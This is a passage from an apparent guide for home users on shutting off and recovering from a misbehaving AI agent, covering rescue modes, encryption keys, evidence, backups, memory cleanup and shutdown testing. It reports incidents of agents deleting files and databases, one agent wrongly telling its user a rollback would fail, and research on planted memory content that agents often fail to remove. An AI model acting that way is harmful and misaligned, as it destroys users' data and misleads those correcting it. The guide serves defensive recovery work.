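Windows opens the recovery environment automatically after several failed starts. According to Microsoft's *Windows recovery environment*, the owner can also force it to open. She turns the computer on, holds down the power button when the logo appears until the machine switches off, repeats this once, and lets the third start continue. If Windows still works, holding Shift while clicking Restart is a gentler way to open the environment.

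To reach safe mode from there, she chooses Troubleshoot > Advanced options > Startup Settings > Restart and presses 4. Pressing 5 starts safe mode with networking, which she should avoid if she is trying to isolate an agent. She may need to enter the recovery key during these steps.

In safe mode, Windows starts only the drivers and services on a list in the registry, and it normally ignores programs set to start at login. A program with administrator rights can add itself to that list. The owner should therefore look for the agent in Task Manager's Details tab. This command prints the list for safe mode without networking:

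```
reg query HKLM\SYSTEM\CurrentControlSet\Control\SafeBoot\Minimal
```

The list has dozens of entries that mean little to most people, so it is useful to save a copy before installing the agent to compare with the list afterward.

If safe mode doesn't start, Windows RE has a Command Prompt, from which she can delete a faulty file or disable a service in the installed copy of Windows. For a service called `ai-harness`:

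```
reg load HKLM\Offline C:\Windows\System32\config\SYSTEM
reg query HKLM\Offline\Select /v Current
reg add HKLM\Offline\ControlSet001\Services\ai-harness /v Start /t REG_DWORD /d 4 /f
reg unload HKLM\Offline
```

The value 4 means "disabled". The second command normally prints `0x1`, which corresponds to `ControlSet001`. The installed Windows may have a drive letter other than C: in this environment, so she should first find the drive that contains her files.

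The Windows Recovery Environment (Windows RE) requires an intact recovery partition, which an agent asked to free up disk space could delete. While the computer is healthy, running `reagentc /info` in Terminal as an administrator should show that Windows RE is enabled. If Windows RE is missing when it is needed, the user can start the computer from a USB recovery drive, or use another PC to make installation media and choose "Repair my PC" during setup.

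### Quick Machine Recovery

Four months after the CrowdStrike failure, Microsoft announced Quick Machine Recovery, which is meant to repair that kind of fault without a technician at each computer. After repeated failed starts, the PC opens Windows RE, connects to the internet and searches Windows Update for a fix. If it finds one, it installs the fix and restarts. Microsoft's *Quick machine recovery* lists the feature as on by default in Windows Home and on Windows Pro computers that no organisation manages.

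Searching for a fix from Microsoft probably won't help with damage done by an agent. Microsoft told testers that it analyses crash data from affected computers and, if it detects a widespread outage, a response team develops a repair. Microsoft is unlikely to prepare one for a GRUB or driver setting that an agent changed on a single desktop. The search is still worth a few minutes, because the owner may have blamed the agent for a fault that a Windows update caused.

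Quick Machine Recovery needs an internet connection to search for a fix. It supports wired connections and Wi-Fi networks with a WPA or WPA2 password, so a hotel network with a login page won't work. If it finds nothing, Windows offers the other recovery tools, including Startup Repair, which works locally. Microsoft's *Quick Machine Recovery in Windows* explains how to start the search manually from Troubleshoot > Advanced options > Quick machine recovery.

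The command `reagentc /getrecoverysettings` shows whether the feature is on. Its output can include a Wi-Fi password in plain text, so the owner shouldn't paste it into a forum or an AI chat.

### Point-in-time restore

Point-in-time restore returns the whole Windows drive to an earlier state, including documents, apps and settings. The older System Restore leaves personal files alone. Both use the same snapshot technology, according to Microsoft's June 2026 announcement, *Point-in-time restore for Windows 11 is now generally available* (Vargas, 2026). Home users get point-in-time restore by default only if their Windows volume is at least 200 GB (Vargas, 2026). Those with smaller volumes can turn it on in Settings > System > Recovery.

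Windows takes a snapshot about every 24 hours and deletes it after at most 72, and home users can't change either figure. If the computer has been on throughout, the oldest snapshot is therefore between

$$72 - 24 = 48 \quad \text{and} \quad 72$$

hours old. A change that an agent made yesterday is normally reversible, one from two and a half days ago may not be, and one from last week isn't. The snapshots may also use only 2% of the disk by default, or 10 GB on a 500 GB disk. When they reach the limit, Windows deletes the oldest early, so an agent that rewrites many large files may shorten the period. A program with administrator rights can normally delete such snapshots altogether.

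The restore works offline because the snapshots are on the computer. The owner starts it in Windows RE under Troubleshoot > Point-in-time restore. Microsoft's *Point-in-time restore for Windows* says she needs as much free space as the total size of the snapshots, and the recovery key if BitLocker is on. She shouldn't switch the computer off during the restore, and a laptop should be plugged in.

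Restoring a snapshot erases everything the user has done on the drive since it was taken, including new documents, so she should first copy these to another drive from Windows RE or a USB system. Restoring also undoes her work to shut off the agent. If she disabled the agent on Tuesday and restores a snapshot from Monday, the agent's account and services are active again and may start before she logs in. Monday's local passwords and any security holes patched since then also return. Tokens she revoked at an online service stay revoked. She should disconnect the network before restoring, run the stop script as soon as she can log in, and install updates only after checking that the agent is off.

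System Restore is the alternative if the fault is older than three days. It keeps restore points until it runs out of space, but it is switched off on many PCs. It can also bring back a service the owner had disabled.

### Cloud Rebuild and other ways to reinstall Windows

Cloud Rebuild, which Microsoft added to Windows 11 in late 2026, reinstalls Windows without a USB stick. It downloads both Windows and the computer's drivers from Windows Update. Microsoft's *Announcing new builds for July 6 2026* (2026), which introduced the preview, contrasts it with Reset this PC, an older tool that depends partly on the health of the installed system. According to the Japanese technology site @IT (2026), Cloud Rebuild is part of the November 10 security update, but Microsoft is turning it on gradually, so an up-to-date PC may not have it yet.

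@IT's *【Win11新機能】もうインストールメディアは不要？* lists the conditions for using a new Windows 11 feature that may make installation media unnecessary. The PC needs Windows 11 version 25H2, 26H1 or 26H2, a working Windows Recovery Environment (Windows RE), mains power throughout, and a network connection that Windows RE can use. Windows Update must also have the drivers for that model. A PC that breaks before receiving the update that adds the feature can't get it afterwards.

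The owner starts Cloud rebuild from the Troubleshoot menu. It deletes her local documents, apps, accounts and settings, and she chooses how thoroughly. The faster option removes the files but may leave data that specialist software can recover. The other uses the drive's own erase function and can't be reversed. If the PC has several disks, she also chooses whether to erase all of them or only the one with Windows. One user quoted in Cybernews' *Windows 11 Cloud Rebuild can restore unbootable PCs* fears that the tool will destroy backups. It will if they are on a disk it erases, so the owner should unplug her backup drive before starting.

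Cloud Rebuild may also be missing when the user most needs it. In July, Tittel tested the preview on a Lenovo workstation for *Cloud Rebuild Requires Registry Access*. The option appeared when he started Windows RE from the computer's own disk, but not when he used a USB recovery drive he had just made on the same machine. He attributes this to the drive being unable to read the installed Windows registry. His explanation is plausible, but he tested only one computer and an unfinished version. If the released version behaves the same way, someone whose recovery partition is gone can't use Cloud Rebuild and will need installation media. Tittel suggests opening Windows RE while the PC is still working to check for the option, then exiting without using it.

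Some PCs can reinstall Windows even if the recovery partition is missing. Microsoft's *About Connected System Recovery* describes a tool that downloads Windows RE over the internet and rebuilds Windows using information the manufacturer stored in the firmware. The tool erases and repartitions the disk.

"Reset this PC" is less drastic because it can keep personal files. It offers "Cloud download" and "Local reinstall", and only the local option works offline.

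| Windows tool | Works offline? | What it removes | What is left of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup Repair | Yes | Nothing | Everything |
| Quick Machine Recovery | No | Nothing in normal use | Everything |
| System Restore | Yes | System changes since the restore point | Its files, and perhaps services she had disabled |
| Point-in-time restore | Yes | All changes to the Windows drive since the snapshot | The agent as it was at the time |
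| Reset this PC, keeping files | Yes, with "Local reinstall" | Apps and settings | Possibly its files, including scripts and keys |
| Cloud Rebuild | No | Everything on the Windows disk | Nothing on that disk |

None of these tools affects an agent that runs in the cloud, or the tokens it holds.

### Rescue modes on a Mac

An agent is less likely to stop a Mac from starting. Since 2020, macOS has kept its own system files on a sealed volume that even an administrator can't change in normal use. An agent can still damage apps, settings and launchd jobs, which are on a separate data volume.

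On a Mac with an Apple chip, the owner shuts the computer down and then holds the power button until the startup options appear. To start in safe mode, she selects the disk, holds Shift and clicks "Continue in Safe Mode". To open macOS Recovery, Apple's built-in repair system, she chooses Options. On an Intel Mac, she holds Shift during startup for safe mode or Command+R for Recovery.

Safe mode skips login items and any extensions that macOS doesn't need. It would be unwise to assume that it also skips every background job in `/Library/LaunchDaemons`, so she should run `pgrep -l -U aiagent` in Terminal. If the agent is there, or safe mode doesn't start, she can move its job file away from Recovery, where the installed system isn't running. She mounts the data volume in Disk Utility, which may ask for a password, and opens Terminal. For a volume named "Data":

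```
mv /Volumes/Data/Library/LaunchDaemons/local.ai-harness.plist \
   /Volumes/Data/Users/Shared/
```

Some Macs call the volume "Macintosh HD - Data", and the path then needs quotation marks.

If she uses Time Machine, Apple's backup program, the Mac also keeps local snapshots for about a day. Recovery can return the data volume to one of them. As on Windows, this discards documents saved after the snapshot and can bring the agent back.

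"Reinstall macOS" in Recovery replaces the system but normally keeps apps, accounts and files. It repairs damaged system files but doesn't remove the agent or its launchd jobs. To remove them this way, the owner has to erase the Mac first. Recovery downloads macOS from Apple, so it can't reinstall offline. A USB installer avoids most of the download, but a recent Mac still needs the internet to activate after being erased. Intel Macs with Apple's T2 security chip won't start from a USB installer until the owner allows it in Recovery's Startup Security Utility. She should change this setting when she makes the installer.

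If Recovery is damaged on a Mac with an Apple chip, the user can connect a second Mac with a USB-C cable and "revive" the damaged Mac without erasing its data. The "restore" option erases everything.

### Rescue modes on Linux

On Linux, the owner can often start the installed system without the agent and change nothing else. Tapping Esc just after the manufacturer's logo usually opens GRUB's menu, though on older computers she holds Shift instead. After a kernel upgrade, the first thing to try is an earlier kernel, listed under "Advanced options". If a service is at fault, she selects the normal entry, presses `e`, finds the line that begins with `linux` and adds one of these options at the end. She then presses Ctrl+X to start the computer, and the change applies only to that startup.

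| Option | What starts |
|---|---|
| `systemd.mask=ai-harness.service` | Everything except this service |
| `systemd.unit=rescue.target` | The disks, basic services and a root shell, without the network |
| `systemd.unit=emergency.target` | A root shell and almost nothing else |

If the agent is a system service that makes the computer hang at startup, the first option is enough. If the agent runs as a user service, `systemd.mask=user@1001.service` blocks its account's entire systemd user instance. In any of these modes, `pgrep -l -U aiagent` shows whether the agent is running.

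The rescue and emergency shells usually require the root password. Many distributions don't set one, and some of these won't open the shell without it. The owner should try rescue mode before it is needed and set a root password if necessary. Ubuntu also has a "recovery mode" entry under "Advanced options", which normally works without a root password.

If GRUB is broken, she needs a live USB stick, which starts a complete Linux system without touching the internal disk. Most distributions' installation sticks can do this. For a simple encrypted disk, the commands to disable the agent are:

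```
lsblk -f
sudo cryptsetup open /dev/nvme0n1p3 rescue
sudo mount /dev/mapper/rescue /mnt
sudo systemctl --root=/mnt disable ai-harness.service
ls -lt /mnt/etc/default /mnt/etc/grub.d | head -20
```

`lsblk` shows the names of the partitions, which differ between computers. Some distributions place another layer, called LVM, inside the encrypted partition, and she then mounts the volume that `lsblk` lists under `rescue`. The last line shows recently changed settings, including GRUB's, so it may reveal what the agent edited. After correcting the file, she rebuilds GRUB's menu. On Ubuntu or Debian:

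```
for d in dev proc sys run; do sudo mount --rbind /$d /mnt/$d; done
sudo chroot /mnt
mount -a
update-grub
```

The second line makes the shell treat the repaired disk as the running system, and the third mounts its boot partitions. This would probably have been enough to repair Shlegeris's desktop if the edited configuration caused the problem.

The owner can roll the system back to an earlier state only if she or the distribution set this up beforehand. openSUSE normally takes a snapshot before and after each software change and lists the snapshots in the boot menu. Linux Mint includes Timeshift, which does something similar once she turns it on. By default, neither changes her documents, so restoring a snapshot undoes damage to the system without losing recent work.

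Reinstalling the operating system from a USB stick often works offline. The installer erases the chosen disk unless the home folders are on a separate partition and the user chooses to keep it.

### Why the disk asks for a recovery key

Disk encryption protects the owner's files if someone steals the computer, but she has to unlock the disk before she can repair it. On most Windows PCs, a security chip called the TPM holds a key that unlocks the disk, so she never types a password for it. The chip releases the key only if the computer has started in the expected way.

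To check this, the firmware and boot loader record a fingerprint of each program or setting in the TPM before using it. The TPM combines each new fingerprint with the value it already holds:

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(x))$$

Here x is the program or setting, H is a function that turns any data into a short fingerprint, and ‖ means one value follows the other. Each result depends on everything before it, so one change early in the boot chain alters the final value. The TPM then doesn't release the key, and Windows requires the 48-digit recovery key. This happens whether the change came from a thief, an owner updating the firmware, or an agent changing a boot setting.

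On recent PCs, BitLocker mainly checks the Secure Boot settings and the certificates that the firmware trusts, so turning Secure Boot off to start from an unusual USB stick is a common cause of prompts for the recovery key. Before making such a change, the owner can pause the check for one restart by running `Suspend-BitLocker -MountPoint "C:" -RebootCount 1` in PowerShell as an administrator.

FileVault on a Mac and most encrypted Linux systems require a password instead. They don't usually show unexpected recovery prompts, but someone who forgets the password still needs a recovery key or a second passphrase.

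### The Secure Boot certificates of 2026

The certificates that most Windows PCs use for Secure Boot began to expire in June 2026, and Microsoft has been distributing new ones through Windows Update. According to Microsoft's *November 11, 2025—KB5068861 (OS Build 26100.7171)* (2025), PCs without the new certificates will continue to start and install standard updates.

@IT reports that installing the new certificates unexpectedly sent some PCs into BitLocker recovery, probably because the TPM records those certificates. Windows normally prepares BitLocker for such a change, but evidently this didn't work everywhere. @IT doesn't say how many PCs were affected. It recommends finding and backing up the recovery key before installing the update, and the November update was still distributing certificates.

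Such a prompt shows only that the boot measurements changed. An owner who had just shut off an agent could easily mistake it for sabotage, so she should check recent updates before drawing conclusions.

### A key kept only in an online account

Windows often saves the recovery key to the owner's Microsoft account when it turns encryption on, but she may be unable to sign in to that account when she needs the key. Suppose that an agent or an intruder had access to her email, so she changed her Microsoft password from her phone. When she next tries to sign in, Microsoft sends a confirmation code to a mailbox that she can open only on the locked computer. Without the code she can't get the key, and Microsoft's support staff can't replace a lost one.

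A printed copy of the BitLocker recovery key removes this dependency. In an administrator's Terminal on Windows, `manage-bde -protectors -get C:` displays the key and its identifier. The recovery screen shows the same identifier, so she can find the right key if the household has several computers. To test the printout, she can open Command Prompt in Windows RE, which usually asks for the key.

On a Mac, `sudo fdesetup validaterecovery` checks a FileVault recovery key, and `sudo fdesetup changerecovery -personal` creates a new one. On Linux, `sudo cryptsetup luksAddKey /dev/nvme0n1p3` adds a second passphrase that the owner can write down, and `sudo cryptsetup open --test-passphrase /dev/nvme0n1p3` tests it. If an agent damages the header, the small area of an encrypted Linux disk that holds its key data, no passphrase will work. Running `sudo cryptsetup luksHeaderBackup /dev/nvme0n1p3 --header-backup-file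 header.img` beforehand saves a copy of the header, which belongs on a drive that the agent can't reach.

An agent with administrator rights can read the BitLocker recovery key with the same command the owner uses. The key is useless without the disk, so replacing it is less urgent than revoking tokens, but the owner should do it before the laptop next leaves the house. `manage-bde -protectors -delete C: -type RecoveryPassword` removes the old key, and `manage-bde -protectors -add C: -RecoveryPassword` creates a new one, which she then prints.

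### The rescue kit

The owner can put the recovery kit together in an afternoon. They should keep it where the agent can't reach it, which means unplugging any USB stick after use.

- **A tested USB stick for each operating system in the house.** For Windows, this means installation media on a stick of at least 8 GB. It is best to make it on a computer the agent has never used. To test it, she starts the computer from the stick, confirms that the keyboard works and the internal disk is visible, and leaves without installing anything. She should make a new stick after the Secure Boot certificates change, because firmware that stops trusting an old signature will refuse an old stick.
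- **The printed recovery key**, with its identifier and the name of the computer. A copy in the laptop bag would help a thief, so it should be at home or with a relative.
- **The password of the recovery account**, also on paper, together with the root password on Linux and the firmware password if she has set one.
- **A second device** that can open her email and her Apple or Microsoft account without help from the broken computer. A phone is enough to look up instructions and revoke access. Making a new USB stick usually takes another computer, which a neighbour may be able to lend.
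- **A charger and a network cable**, with an adapter if the laptop has no socket for one. Cloud Rebuild needs mains power, and both it and Quick Machine Recovery need a connection when Wi-Fi may not work.

She should repeat the test after each major system update. On Windows, she can use the same restart to check that Windows RE opens and accepts the printed key, and to see whether it offers Cloud Rebuild yet.

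## Restoring data and deciding whether to bring the AI back

Once the agent is off and the owner can log in, she should wait to restore missing files, because restoring them can overwrite traces of what the agent changed and when. She should first pause her backup program and unplug the backup drive, since the next scheduled backup might replace good copies with damaged ones. Then she should save the evidence to an external drive that the agent has never used. If she has no backup, she should also stop using the computer's own disk, because undelete software can find a file only until something else reuses its space. On a solid-state drive, it often finds nothing.

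### What to record first

On Linux, with the external drive mounted at `/media/evidence` and an incident that began after 2 PM on December 7:

```
sudo -i
cd /media/evidence
ps -eo user,pid,ppid,lstart,args > processes.txt
journalctl --since "2026-12-07 14:00" > system-log.txt
find /home /srv/agent -newerct "2026-12-07 14:00" \
  -printf '%C+ %u %p\n' | sort > changes.txt
tar -cf openclaw.tar /tmp/openclaw /home/aiagent/.openclaw
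```

The process list is most useful if she makes it while the agent is frozen, because after she kills the agent, the list shows only the processes that are still running. `changes.txt` lists recently changed files by time. Deleted files don't appear in it, but the folders that contained them do, because deleting a file changes its folder. On a Mac, `log show --start "2026-12-07 14:00:00"` prints the system log from that time on. On Windows, `wevtutil epl System D:\system.evtx` saves the System log to drive D:, and File Explorer can sort search results by date modified.

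The last command copies OpenClaw's records. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, located them by running OpenClaw in a virtual machine, copying the disk after each action and comparing successive copies. Almost everything was in the `.openclaw` folder. The most informative files were the session transcripts, `agents/<id>/sessions/*.jsonl`, which contain the conversation and every command the agent ran. `cron/jobs.json` lists the scheduled jobs, and `cron/runs` shows when they ran. Gruber and Hilgert tested a version from February 2026, and later versions may store some of this elsewhere.

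The exception was the runtime log, which is in `/tmp/openclaw`. Many Linux systems empty `/tmp` at every restart, so if she can, she should copy this log before the reboot step in the emergency order. The archive also contains the agent's tokens and private messages. OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* advises removing such details before sharing a transcript.

Outgoing messages may be stored only on the mail provider's servers. From a clean device, she should save screenshots of the sent and deleted folders and the provider's list of recent logins.

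### The agent's explanation is not evidence

In July 2025, an agent made by the company Replit deleted a business's database. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told the owner, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data by hand. If he had believed it, he might have given up.

A model writes its explanation afterwards from whatever is in its context, and the explanation may be plausible whether or not it matches what happened. It can still suggest where to look. In February 2026, Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to organise his wife's desktop, and it deleted 15 years of family photos. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* describes a screenshot in which the agent wrote that its script had run `rm -rf`, a command that deletes a folder without asking, on what it "thought was a separate empty folder".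 The user can check the command and the folder against the transcript, but not what the agent "thought". Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes an agent's apology for deleting files "through my own carelessness", which gives the professor even less to check.

The harness records the commands and results in a transcript, so they are better evidence than the agent's remarks about them. But the user account the agent runs under can usually edit the transcript, so the owner should compare it with records the agent couldn't change, such as the system log (if the agent had no administrator rights) and the mail provider's list of logins.

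### Backups the agent can't delete

A useful backup is versioned, meaning it keeps earlier copies of a file when the file changes or disappears. At least one copy must also be somewhere that neither the AI account nor the owner's everyday session can delete it.

In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) tested backups of an agent's memory and settings files on Linux. Backups stored under the agent's account worked as well as those under a separate, protected account when an attack damaged only the original files, but only the protected backups survived when the attack also tried to destroy the backups.

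PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database in April 2026 when a coding agent deleted it with one request to the hosting provider, Railway. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains that the request also deleted the backups because they were on the same storage volume. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

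| Where the backup is | What can delete it |
|---|---|
| A folder or plugged-in drive that the owner can write to | Any program in her session |
| A drive that only an administrator can write to | A program with administrator rights |
| An online service or second computer that accepts new backups but not deletions | Someone with that service's or computer's own administrator login |
| An unplugged drive | Nothing on the computer |

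Two external drives are the simplest solution for most households. One stays plugged in for hourly backups, and the owner swaps it with the other every week. An owner who backs up to a second computer can use restic or Borg, free programs that can run in a mode that adds backups but doesn't delete old ones.

To test the backup, she should try to delete an unimportant file in it from her everyday account. The deletion should fail. She should also restore a folder and note how long it takes, because she can't predict the results from published research. *Always-On Agents*, a survey from June 2026, found that 27 of 435 works on agents' memory covered rollback, and none measured how often recovery succeeded, how much it lost or what it cost. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, only 2 of 452 catalogued safeguards concern recovery.

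### A synchronised folder is not a backup

Services such as iCloud Drive, OneDrive and Dropbox sync a folder across several devices, so if an agent deletes a file on one device, the service deletes it on the others. Davidov's photos disappeared from iCloud for this reason, according to The Indian Express' *‘I nearly had a heart attack’*. They weren't in the Trash because `rm` bypasses it. His wife didn't use Time Machine, and disk recovery tools found nothing.

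Apple's support staff then told him that iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days, and he began downloading tens of thousands of them. The photos were saved only because he noticed in time. Mint's *Claude AI nearly erases 15 years of photos* quotes him as relieved that the agent had reported the error at once, before the recovery option expired. If an agent deletes a folder without reporting it and nobody opens that folder for two months, the 30 days will already have passed. An agent logged in to the owner's account might also be able to empty the deleted-files folder.

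### An hourly backup and a 40-minute deletion

Suppose the owner's computer backs up every hour, starting at 2:00 PM. At 2:30, an agent starts deleting a folder of 12,000 files at 300 a minute, and finishes at 3:10. When the 3:00 backup runs, 9,000 of the files are gone.

If the agent deletes a file at time d, and the last backup containing it ran at time b, she loses the changes made during

$$d - b$$

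| Files | Last backup containing them | What she loses |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 deleted between 2:30 and 3:00 | 2:00 | Changes made after 2:00, a period of 30 to 60 minutes |
| 3,000 deleted between 3:00 and 3:10 | 3:00 | At most 10 minutes of changes |
| Any created after 2:00 and deleted before 3:00 | None | The whole file |

She should restore each deleted file from the last backup that contains it. Returning the whole disk to its state at 2:00 would also discard 70 minutes of work in folders the agent never touched. She should restore into a new folder so that a mistake doesn't overwrite anything.

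An unversioned backup only mirrors the current files, so the 3:00 run removes 9,000 files from the backup as well. If she unplugs the drive at 3:10, she saves the other 3,000. If she doesn't notice until after 4:00, all 12,000 are gone from the backup. A faster deletion can leave a mirror intact for longer. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that rate, 12,000 files take about 25 seconds, and she would have almost half an hour to unplug the drive before the 3:00 backup.

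If the agent altered files instead of deleting them, the 3:00 backup may contain the altered versions, so she needs the 2:00 copies. Chen, Denis and colleagues don't solve the general problem that a recent backup may include the damage, while an older one loses more good work. The times in `changes.txt` and the transcript help her choose a backup.

### What an old snapshot brings back

A snapshot can restore every file correctly and still leave the computer in an unsafe state, because restoring it doesn't undo changes outside the computer. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Safe to Resume?* with the built-in checkpoints of several agents. In one demonstration, an agent paid an invoice that it had permission to pay once. After a rollback to before the payment, the agent still had the permission but no record of having used it, so it paid again. A rollback can also erase the agent's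 record of a key it created without disabling the key, so the owner can't rely on that record when she checks each service for unfamiliar keys.

A token revoked at an online service stays revoked after a restore, but one that she only deleted from her disk comes back and still works. A restore can also bring back access she had removed if her own computer checks it. For instance, OpenClaw's Gateway can keep its connection password in its settings file, so restoring last week's file makes last week's password valid again. Similarly, restoring an old `authorized_keys` file lets an SSH key she had removed from it work again.

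Harmful instructions can return in the same way. If an agent saved one on Monday and the owner found and removed it on Thursday, Wednesday's snapshot still contains it. She should restore her documents and leave out the agent's home folder, its services and its scheduled jobs.

### Checking the parts of the AI stack

| Part | Available check | If it fails or doesn't exist |
|---|---|---|
| Model files | Compare their hash with the publisher's | Download them again |
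| Harness code | The publisher's signature | Reinstall from the publisher |
| Settings | Compare with a copy from before the incident | Start from the defaults |
| Saved instructions | Compare with the owner's own copy and read every line | Write them again |
| Add-ons and connectors | A hash or signature, which proves only where they came from | Remove them |
| Stored memory | None | Discard it |
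| Old conversations | None | Keep them as evidence and start a new one |

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, like those that the TPM records at startup. `sha256sum` prints it on Linux, `shasum -a 256` on a Mac and `Get-FileHash` in PowerShell. The owner should look up the publisher's hash on another device and compare the two. A match shows that she has the file the publisher released, but not that the model is safe. She can't check a cloud model this way.

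On a Mac, `codesign --verify --deep --strict` followed by the app's path checks the app's signature, and `Get-AuthenticodeSignature` does this on Windows. Many agents are unsigned scripts, which are quicker to reinstall than to inspect. The OpenClaw settings to read first are those that control who can connect to the Gateway, who can send it messages, and which tools run with extra rights. OpenClaw's developers also recommend running `openclaw security audit --deep`.

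Add-ons need more suspicion, because their publisher may be malicious. A recent detector of malicious add-ons didn't flag one that Wu and colleagues wrote for their tests. The owner should reinstall only the add-ons she needs, from publishers she has reason to trust.

A hash is almost useless for checking stored memory, because the agent changes its memory during normal work. Chen, Denis and colleagues tried AIDE, a program that compares files before and after a session. It flagged 52 of 55 attacks, but it also flagged all 32 harmless sessions in which the agent had updated its own files.

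Asking the agent to clean its memory isn't reliable either. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted harmful content in 310 test cases and ran them on 24 combinations of harness, memory program and model, including OpenClaw and Hermes. The content stayed in memory in 84.2% of runs. When asked to repair its memory, the agent removed the harmful content and kept the useful notes in only 56.1% of the affected runs. In some of the failed repairs, it may have deleted too much rather than too little. The researchers judged success by comparing the memory before and after, rather than relying on the agent's claim to have deleted something.

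The owner should therefore save a copy of the memory as evidence and start with an empty one. In OpenClaw, she needs to remove both the notes in `workspace` and the search database in the `memory` folder, because the database contains pieces of the notes. She can then retype the few facts she wants the agent to know.

### Conditions for bringing the agent back

Lu asks test laboratories to check an agent's configuration and review any saved state before restarting it. At home, the owner should also meet these conditions:

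1. She knows the cause or has limited the damage it could do again. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a case with a known cause. A test script correctly recognised Sebastien Guillemot's home folder as dangerous to delete, but its cleanup step reused the same variable name and deleted the folder. An owner who can't find the cause can still give the agent a copy of a folder instead of the original.
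2. All the agent's credentials are new, and she has revoked the old ones.
3. The agent has fewer grants than before. Surapani and colleagues argue that a person should be able to trace an agent's actions to what they delegated, limit them and contest them afterwards. An agent that drafts emails for her to send is easier to hold to this than one that sends them.
4. She has tested the stop script on the new installation. Reinstalling can change the name of a service, and the old script would then miss it.
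5. She watches the first jobs and checks the results herself.

A few successful jobs prove little. Gruber and Hilgert point out that the same input needn't lead an agent to take the same steps, so repeating the job that went wrong may not reproduce the fault. If a fault occurs in one job in twenty, independently each time, the chance of ten clean jobs in a row is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

It takes 59 clean jobs to bring that chance below 5%. Few people will watch that many, which is a good reason to keep the AI's permissions limited even after the trial period.

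### Leaving it off

An owner who can't meet these conditions should leave the agent off, and one who can may still decide that it isn't worth the trouble. If the agent saves her two hours a month and an incident takes twenty hours to fix, it saves time overall only if the chance of an incident is below 10% a month. Many agents would meet that threshold, but the calculation doesn't work for files that can't be replaced, such as family photos. Davidov himself advised against letting the agent "touch anything that is hard to repair". The owner could instead use a chatbot that has no access to her files or accounts and copy its suggestions over herself.

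Ordinary software can do much of the agent's routine work:

| The agent's job | Without the agent |
|---|---|
| Sorting mail | Filters in the mail provider's settings |
| Renaming many files | The file manager's own renaming tool, or PowerRename on Windows |
| Reminders | A calendar |
| Regular payments | Standing orders at the bank |
| Finding documents | The computer's built-in search |

The saved copy of `cron/jobs.json` shows which regular jobs have stopped, and she should take over those with deadlines first. OpenClaw's notes are plain text, so she can read them in any text editor, but she should check any payment details against the original invoice. In one of Chen, Xie and colleagues' examples, an agent saves a supplier's temporary account number without its expiry date. A person who relied on that note would also send the money to the wrong account.

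## Testing the shutdown against stolen credentials

The AI account, the stop script and the recovery key each depend on a credential that somebody could steal. The owner can find out how much harm a theft would do by rehearsing the shutdown on a test system and treating one credential as stolen. She or a relative plays the intruder, logging in with that credential and trying only what it ordinarily permits.

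### Five measurements

| Measurement | How to take it | Suggested limit |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the last effect | From starting the stop script to the last effect at its destination | 10 seconds |
| Late effects | Count effects that occur after the script reports that the agent has stopped | 0 |
| Surviving processes | Count the agent's processes after the stop, and again after a reboot | 0 both times |
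| Working grants | Try each token, key, session and folder permission | 0 |
| Time to a working login | From starting the script until a person has logged in to the recovery account, opened a file and changed a network setting | 5 minutes |

The owner should write down her own limits, such as how long a stop may take, before the first trial. Khan did this in his framework tests, so each run either passed or failed. If she sets the limit after seeing a stop take 14 seconds, she may be tempted to accept 15.

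Suppose she starts the script at 2:00:00 PM and it prints "stopped" at 2:00:04. The agent's last two effects happen at 2:00:02 and 2:00:06. The time to the last effect is six seconds, and one effect is late. Khan counts an effect from the moment the tool can no longer take it back, such as when it hands an email over for delivery. If the computer's clock and the mail server's differ by three seconds, she can't tell whether the second effect was late, so she should compare the clocks first.

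A result of "no late effects" also depends on how long she watches. Ninety minutes is long enough for a one-hour token to expire and a 30-minute heartbeat to run, but it can miss a job scheduled for 3:00 AM.

### A test system that can't do real damage

The easiest test system is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. The owner installs the operating system from scratch, sets up the agent and stop script as they are on her own computer, and saves a snapshot, which she restores before each trial. She shouldn't copy her real disk, because the copy would contain her real tokens. She should also turn off shared folders and the shared clipboard, since they connect the virtual machine to her files.

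Lu recommends this arrangement for testing AI systems, with evaluators free to relax selected safeguards inside the test environment while the controls that prevent real harm stay outside it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises similar advice that the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 for organisations that train or evaluate agents. The agencies' advice includes using single-use infrastructure, which at home means deleting the virtual machine after the tests.

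A virtual machine is a poor substitute for the real firmware, power button and graphics card. To test those, she can install the system on a spare disk and disconnect her normal one. Disconnecting it matters even if it is encrypted, because encryption prevents the test system from reading the disk but not from erasing it.

All accounts in the test are dummies, with no payment card, real contacts or link to her real mailbox. For most trials she doesn't need a model either. A small program can run as the agent's service, under the AI account, and produce a numbered effect about once a second. On Linux:

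```
#!/bin/bash
n=0
while true; do
  n=$((n+1))
  touch "/srv/agent/test/$n"
  /usr/bin/curl -s -m 2 -o /dev/null "http://192.168.56.1:8080/$n"
  sleep 1
done
```

The first effect is a file in a test folder, whose time stamp shows when the program created it. The second is a request to a recorder, here a second computer or virtual machine with the address 192.168.56.1. On the recorder, she runs this in an empty folder:

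```
python3 -m http.server 8080 2> ../effects.log
```

The log records the time of each request. The requests get a "not found" reply, which doesn't matter. A gap in the request numbers means that a request never arrived or the recorder missed it. For the mail trials, she also has the program send a numbered message to a test mailbox every minute.

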